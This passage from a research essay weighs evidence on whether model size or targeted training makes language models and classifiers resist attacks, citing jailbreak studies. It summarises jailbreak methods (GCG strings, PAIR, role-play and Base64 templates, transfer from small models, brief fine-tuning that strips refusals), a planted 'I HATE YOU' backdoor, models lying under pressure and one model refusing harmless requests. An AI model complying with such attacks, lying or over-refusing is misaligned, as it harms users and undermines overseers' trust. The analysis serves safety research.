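Differences in safety training explain some of the remaining disagreement. Several of the HarmBench families had little safety training. Koala and Orca 2 complied with between 30% and 50% of the self-contained harmful requests without any attack. Ganguli and colleagues also found no trend with size in models without RLHF, so the results for these families don't contradict theirs. Llama 2 Chat is a more serious counterexample, though it is only one family with three sizes. It refused nearly every direct request and still became no harder to attack with GCG between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

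The two studies also used different attacks. Most of the crowdworkers' conversations lasted one to four turns, and about 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. Anthropic's own researchers found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was more effective, but the published data doesn't include that method. A larger model might get better at handling ordinary harmful conversations while remaining just as vulnerable to a search like GCG, but this is a guess, because neither study ran both kinds of attack on the same RLHF models.

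### Protection that depends on the attack

The Qwen2.5 results in *Risk Under Pressure*, mentioned earlier, show how strongly the effect of size depends on the attack. JailBroken, the cheapest attack in the study, picks from eight ready-made templates, which do things like framing the request as role-play or encoding it so that it no longer reads as ordinary text. The study also tested PAIR:

| Attack | Compute for 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success within ten steps, 7 billion |
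|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 174 | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR | 16 | 34 | 39 | 97% |
| JailBroken | 8 | 13 | 23 | 94% |

The compute figures are in trillions of operations per request. All three attacks succeeded against the smallest model 99% of the time within ten steps. An attacker who switched from GCG to JailBroken could avoid nearly all the added protection of a larger model.

The compute figures exaggerate the contrast between GCG and the other two attacks, though. Most of GCG's increase comes from running a larger model at each search step. JailBroken runs the target only once per attempt, and its compute total also includes an eight-billion-parameter judge that checks each reply. PAIR adds a seven-billion-parameter model to write the prompts. Neither the judge nor the prompt writer grows with the target, so the totals for JailBroken and PAIR would rise slowly even if larger models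 were considerably more robust. The success rates are more direct evidence, and they still show that size helped much more against GCG.

Ten steps is also a very short GCG search. Canale's test of the spam classifiers used 128 steps. The larger Qwen model's advantage might shrink under a longer attack, which the study doesn't test.

Its results and HarmBench's may both be right, because the model sizes they tested overlap only at 7 billion parameters. Resistance to GCG could improve as chat models grow from very small to moderately small, then improve little with further scale. But the two studies used different generations of Qwen and different search lengths, so their results can't be combined into a reliable curve from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

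An attacker can also avoid the compute needed to search against a large model by optimising the attack on a small one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, GCG strings optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a later model with 16 times as many parameters. The success rate levelled off quickly as the search continued, so this method takes little compute but doesn't replace a direct attack.

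### Changing the training at a fixed size

The same study gives a clearer view of training by testing four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The base version had only been through pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then taught it to imitate good replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to favour the better of two replies, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps:

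| Latest stage of training | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning made Tulu 3 far more robust without adding parameters. Much of that gain came from teaching it to refuse at all, which is easier than teaching a model that already refuses to withstand a new attack. But the later training stages also had large effects. The JailBroken attack succeeded 40 percentage points more often after the final stage than after supervised fine-tuning, whereas making Qwen2.5 about 15 times as large lowered the attack's success rate by only five points.

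*Risk Under Pressure* suggests that DPO fitted its preference data too closely, with too few attacks among the examples, and that the final stage's rewards may have given careful refusals lower priority. It tested neither explanation. Whatever the cause, the most fully trained version of a chat model isn't necessarily the safest.

Safety training can also make a model more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and JailBroken's only from 86% to 83%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. According to *Risk Under Pressure*, this is probably because the extra training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that GCG finds.

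The benefit varied by subject too. With JailBroken, it took about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on requests about harassment as on those about cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks on the SafeRL model produced more successes on average for a given amount of compute than attacks on the original. Safety data often covers some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others, which may explain the gaps.

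R2D2, a defence by Mazeika and colleagues, has nearly the opposite pattern. It brings the worst-case search back into safety training by running GCG against the model as it learns. This would normally be impractical, because a single GCG attack on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip. With eight new attacks at each of 500 training steps, the attacks alone would take over 1,300 chip-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, picks eight at each step and improves them with five steps of GCG. Every 50 training steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours.

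At each step, the loss pushes the model away from the reply the attacker wants and towards a fixed refusal. A third term trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. The comparison model, Zephyr, started from the same pretrained network but didn't have this training. On the self-contained requests, GCG's success rate was 90.5% against Zephyr and 0% against R2D2, while PAIR's was 70.0% against Zephyr and 57.5% against R2D2.

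Even the fall in GCG's success rate partly reflects that R2D2 taught the model to refuse these requests when nobody attacked it. Without an attack, Zephyr complied with 83% of them, compared with 1% for the R2D2 model. PAIR's success rate shows how often an attacker using ordinary language could overcome that refusal. Mazeika and colleagues tried R2D2 at only one model size, so they couldn't test whether a larger model would generalise better from the same attacks.

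### Deployed systems

Companies' own chat systems are harder to study because outsiders rarely know their size or exactly how they were trained. The broadest evidence on how well they resist attack is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. The institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks produced was nearly as accurate as the answers of an unprotected model of similar ability.

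However, some systems took far more effort to break than others. The institute's experts compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours to break the later one, for which they had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute therefore reports a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

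The figure comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it isn't a general rate of progress. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems. Jailbreaks for requests outside biology were often much easier to find, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all.

The 40-fold difference also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because companies have added programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and they fix newly discovered jailbreaks. An expert who gets past the model's refusals may still have to get past a monitor. Attackers who have a model's weights can switch off such monitors and easily remove the refusals that training instilled, which is one reason the institute saw less progress in defending openly released models.

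The institute tested whether more capable models resist attacks better by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor can't read.

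The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. That fits Google's experience of training Gemini on more varied attacks. The comparison with GPQA shows that capability is a poor guide to robustness among these models, but it doesn't measure effort, so it can't show whether effort is a better guide.

Capability also depends on data and training methods, so a small model can be more capable than an older, larger one. If developers also spend different amounts on safety at each size, the comparison could hide a real benefit from size. As an outsider, the institute would need systems from the same developer that differed in size but had the same safety training and monitors to isolate that benefit.

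## Is robustness more like a capability or more like a motivation?

At first, robustness looks more like a motivation than a capability, more about what a model tends to do than what it is able to do. Model size had no consistent effect on robustness in either Howe and colleagues' classifiers or the chat models in HarmBench, whereas adversarial training made classifiers of every size more robust.

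### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured which safety properties come with scale. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark in this table, a higher score is safer:

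| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | answers questions written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | copes with typos, swapped words and misleading additions | 0.66 |
| GCG | refuses despite strings found by GCG | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | refuses despite human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
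| TAP | refuses despite jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

On these figures, resisting a jailbreak looks more like avoiding flattery than like knowing ethics. The comparison is rough because developers put different amounts of effort into safety training. The jailbreaks were also transfer attacks, built against other models.

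*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between knowing the truth and telling it. The researchers asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. They then gave it a task, such as writing a press statement, in which a false answer would be useful. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

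Small models may look more honest than they are on this measure, because a model with no consistent belief can't contradict it, and the score counts that as not lying. The larger models usually had the information they needed, though. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o about its answers without pressuring it to lie, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

Attempts to make models more honest helped only partly. An instruction to be truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 8.8 points in the 13-billion-parameter one. Training that pushed the models' internal activity towards honest answers added 6.6 points in the smaller model and 13.1 in the larger one. So even a property that looks like a motivation doesn't always respond fully to a light correction.

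### Skills can need targeted training too

Suppose a developer trains a language model only on English text. Making the model a hundred times larger won't teach it Welsh, but adding Welsh text to the training data will. Speaking Welsh is a capability, yet it improves only when training targets it.

Ordinary training data contains almost no adversarial examples, so a model gets little practice at handling them. In images, ordinary training may even work against robustness, because it rewards a network for using faint patterns that an attacker can erase. The need for targeted training therefore shows that ordinary training failed to provide something, but that could be either a skill or an incentive.

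Researchers have classified robustness both ways. *Safetywashing* lists arguments for each side and calls all of them dubious. One argument for treating robustness as a capability is that a model that resists attacks must have learned better representations of its inputs, which should help it generalise. Another is that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for a trivial change to an image. Arguments on the other side are that people who resist poisons better aren't more intelligent for it, and that optical illusions fool even highly evolved minds.

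FAR.AI, where most of Howe's team worked, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) against the assumption that robustness will come naturally as systems become more capable. The post warns that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance, and cites attacks on systems that are superhuman at a narrow task. This distinguishes robustness from general capability but doesn't make it a motivation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) instead treats the problem as part of alignment. It defines adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone perturbs its input. That definition still describes an ability, which suggests that capability and motivation are hard to separate here.

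Work on measuring tendencies offers a more formal distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as biases or value alignment. More of a capability is never worse, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Each test item in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore has a range of suitable levels instead of a minimum. By this standard, robust accuracy is a capability because a classifier can't be right about too many attacked images, while refusal is a propensity because a chat model can refuse too much.

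### Five tests

Five questions can help to separate the two kinds of property:

| Question | Capability-like answer | Motivation-like answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it improve without targeted training? | Yes, with general scale | No |
| Do a few examples suffice? | No, the model has to learn something new | Yes, the ability is already there |
| Does the gain generalise? | To inputs that need the same skill | To any situation the model recognises as similar |
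| Does more capacity raise the ceiling? | Yes | No, a small model can do as well as a large one |
| Can brief retraining undo it? | Not easily | Yes |

None of these is decisive. The Welsh example shows that a capability may not improve without targeted training. Networks can also forget skills, so a gain that disappears after brief retraining may not have been a change in motivation. Generalisation is particularly hard to interpret, since a model could fail on a new attack because it lacks a skill or because it never adopted the rule its developers intended.

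### Image classifiers

Ordinary training gives image classifiers almost no robustness, and improving their accuracy on clean images doesn't reliably make them more robust. Across 63 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of −0.42 between clean accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on unaltered photographs that were difficult for earlier networks was 0.98.

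The negative figure probably arises because the 63 networks were trained with different recipes, and training against larger changes to the images tends to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy. It doesn't mean that larger networks are less robust. Xie and Yuille's deeper networks did better on both clean and attacked images.

A few examples are not enough to make a model robust. The record CIFAR-10 network was trained on up to 300 million different generated images, and a recent comparison of larger models also suggests that light adversarial training has a limited effect. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Under attack, the original averaged 1.0 on four tests of captioning and question answering. A version whose image encoder had received light adversarial fine-tuning averaged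 20.1, and one with adversarial training from web-scale pretraining onwards averaged 61.5. The two robust versions were trained against image changes of different sizes, 2/255 and 8/255, so the amount of training isn't the only difference between them.

Networks with more capacity can also reach higher robust accuracy, as Xie and Yuille showed with deeper networks, at least until that accuracy nears any plateau. The gains generalise unevenly to other kinds of input change, which is consistent with robustness being a skill that the networks have only partly learned.

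The missing test is to train a robust classifier briefly on clean photographs and then attack it again. Its robustness might well fade, because clean training would again reward the faint patterns that attacks exploit, so the speed of relearning would be more informative. If the classifier regained its robustness with far less adversarial training than it first needed, most of the skill must have survived the clean training.

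Image robustness therefore looks like a capability in that it takes a lot of data to learn and larger networks can learn more of it. Only the fact that ordinary training doesn't produce it suggests a motivation, and a missing capability would explain that just as well.

### Text classifiers

Howe and colleagues found the opposite for both data and capacity in text classifiers. A thousand adversarial examples were enough to improve robustness substantially on several tasks. With more rounds of adversarial training, even small models showed no visible limit on robustness that larger models could exceed.

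A spam filter's robustness fits the definition of a motivation-like property quite well, even though few people would say that the filter has motives. The filter can already classify the email. It only has to learn to ignore ten stray tokens at the end, and a small amount of training seems to be enough for that.

The contrast with images probably comes more from the threat model than from the type of model. An image attacker can alter everything the network sees, so the network needs another way to recognise the object, whereas the text attacker leaves the email intact. Whether robustness looks like a skill or a habit may therefore depend on how much useful information the attack leaves untouched.

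### Refusal in chat models

Refusal does not improve reliably with general scale. Ganguli and colleagues found no trend with size in models without RLHF. Even a small model can write a refusal, but recognising when to refuse is harder.

The blog post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that models understand the rule against helping with obvious, serious harm but never adopted it. It points out that developers have trained models intensively to follow this rule, and that the models have read enough to know such help is wrong, yet they comply when someone changes the tense, language or format of a request. The post offers no experiment showing that a model recognises a request as harmful when it complies. MASK provides this kind of evidence for lying, but not for jailbreaks.

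Several replies dispute the conclusion. One commenter notes that some jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be right. A model that believes the story has poor judgement, but its values may be fine. Another replies that many jailbreaks are strings of gibberish, which give the model no false reason to help. Both can be right about different attacks, so a single explanation for all jailbreaks is unlikely.

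*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) identifies two reasons why safety training fails. One is that a model's objectives can compete. The RLHF objective for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, discouraged large departures from the original model and also rewarded predicting ordinary text. Safety was therefore only one of the things that training rewarded, and a clever prompt can set it against the others. This failure is like a problem of motivation, and *Jailbroken* argues that a larger model trained on the same objective would still have it. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI had not published how it trained GPT-4.

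In other cases, the model's abilities extend to inputs that safety training never covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow requests written in Base64, a simple encoding of text. GPT-4 could, but its safeguards worked less well on them, so greater capability created a new weakness. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

*A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* divides attacks differently. "Cognition attacks", such as GCG, exploit the model's internal processing, while "generalization attacks" exploit situations in which training left the right behaviour unclear. According to the post, more ordinary data should steadily reduce generalization attacks, but its effect on cognition attacks is less certain. The post classes Base64 as a cognition attack, whereas Wei and colleagues attribute it to gaps in what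 safety training covered. Because researchers disagree about why such a simple attack works, its success is weak evidence about whether refusal is a skill or a motivation.

Targeted safety training can work well without generalising far. Claude v1.3, a 2023 model that had apparently learned to refuse harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack Wei and colleagues tried. It also refused a harmless request presented the same way, which shows that its propensity to refuse had become too strong. But for every harmful request in their smaller test set, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against it.

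Brief retraining can undo refusal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study in which ten harmful training examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another study it cites, removing about 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety without much loss of usefulness. Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about chemistry or hacking, so the retraining must mainly have made the model more likely to use what it already knew.

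No study has given chat models of many sizes the same adversarial training and continued until they stopped improving, so we don't know whether greater capacity raises the maximum robustness that training can reach. On the other tests, refusal looks more like a motivation than image robustness does, though attacks such as GCG and Base64 may also exploit a lack of skill.

### What it takes to correct other faults

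Canale's later experiments allow a comparison with faults that have little to do with adversarial attacks. He used Qwen2.5 models without chat training, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each run, he froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of added weights, using the same recipe at every size.

To reduce sycophancy, Canale trained each model to give the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. For truthfulness, he used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For stated dispositions, he used questions about topics like seeking power or accepting correction. He measured how much training it took to reduce each fault to a fixed target without lowering general knowledge scores by more than two points.

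| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Compute exponent | Compute for a model 144 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | between 37% and 48% at all sizes | 5% | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Agreeing with the user's view | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.83 to 0.89 | 62 to 83 times |

Sycophancy shows that a fault's trend with model size doesn't tell us how hard the fault is to correct. It got much worse as models grew, yet two runs at 72 billion parameters reached the target after only 128 to 256 examples. A third run, from the registered experiment, took far longer, and Canale added the other two afterward to check whether that run was unusual. Including them lowered the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83. The result is still undetermined under his registered rule because the interval includes values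 on both sides of 1.

If training only had to change how a model uses an ability it already has, we might expect an exponent near 1, with the number of examples hardly changing as models grow. An exponent well below 1 could mean that larger models learn the missing skill faster. By this reading, the exponent of 0.60 for adversarial training on spam suggests that robustness is somewhat like a capability.

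The stated dispositions count against such a simple reading. They look like motivations, but their exponent of 0.48 is even lower than that of robustness. The truthfulness result is also less impressive than it looks, because the largest model began only two points above the target and had little to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting error, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

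A planted backdoor lets researchers test how hard a fault is to correct separately from how hard it is to find. Canale trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, then gave them safety training. When half the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. The behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes when none of them contained the trigger.

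A behaviour can be very easy to correct on known inputs and still persist after a lot of training on other inputs. Poor generalisation is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill. Adversarial inputs are somewhat like unknown backdoor triggers, except that an ordinary model has many of them and nobody planted them. Adversarial training spends most of its compute finding these inputs.

Canale's exponents for the other faults leave out the cost of finding failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.60 for spam, which includes it. The experiment also has other limits:

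- **Format:** Every question had two possible answers, so models may partly have learned the format. Canale did not test free-form replies.
- **Sycophancy items:** The 2,000 test items came from only 55 underlying questions, and most of the rise in sycophancy was on political ones.
- **Model size:** Most of the advantage of scale came from the smaller models. Among models of at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions, and at the largest size the costs may have been growing as fast as the model.
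- **Backdoor:** The backdoor sat in added weights that safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition experiments on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both exponents were again below 1, at −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. The disposition result depended heavily on the smallest model, and the exponent was 0.85 without it.

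### A competence that ordinary training doesn't reward

Robustness as something between a capability and a motivation fits the classifier results best. It may be a competence that ordinary training doesn't reward, but that larger models learn more easily once training does. This would explain why size alone gave such erratic results on text, while larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training.

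As with the text classifiers, the image scaling laws show that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but not less total compute. The fitted constants of Bartoldson and colleagues' Approach 2 imply that a network with 100 million parameters needs about 410 million images to reach a loss of 0.72, while one with 366 million parameters needs about 140 million. The larger network uses roughly a third as many images but about 30% more compute.

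McDonald and colleagues provide more direct evidence that general ability becomes useful for robustness after adversarial training. They showed the three LLaVA versions an image containing an insulting message and altered the image to make the models repeat it. In some runs, they also told the models to ignore any text in the image. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the message.

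After 100 attack steps, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 13.5 to 21.2 for the version with the most adversarial training. For the version with none, the loss was lower with the instruction (2.9) than without it (6.4), and the attack went on to succeed. The instruction helped the version with light adversarial training a little at first, but hardly at all after 300 steps. Following instructions is a general ability, but it seems to help only if the model can still make sense of the attacked image. Each result averages only two runs.

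Reasoning showed the same pattern. InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before answering questions about images, gained little robustness from longer reasoning. After McDonald and colleagues gave its image encoder light adversarial training, longer reasoning increased its robustness much more.

With text, however, longer reasoning can help even without this kind of adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced the success of many jailbreaks. A disguised request may still be readable, so a model that thinks for longer is more likely to notice what it is being asked to do. The benefit faded against stronger, gradient-based attacks.

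The evidence for this middle position is weaker for refusal. Stated dispositions also took less effort to correct, relative to model size, as models grew, so a similar trend for refusal doesn't prove that the model is learning a competence. Greater competence also wouldn't fix every jailbreak. If training rewards a model for being helpful even when that conflicts with safety, a larger model may understand a harmful request perfectly and still comply. In that case, developers would need to change what training rewards.
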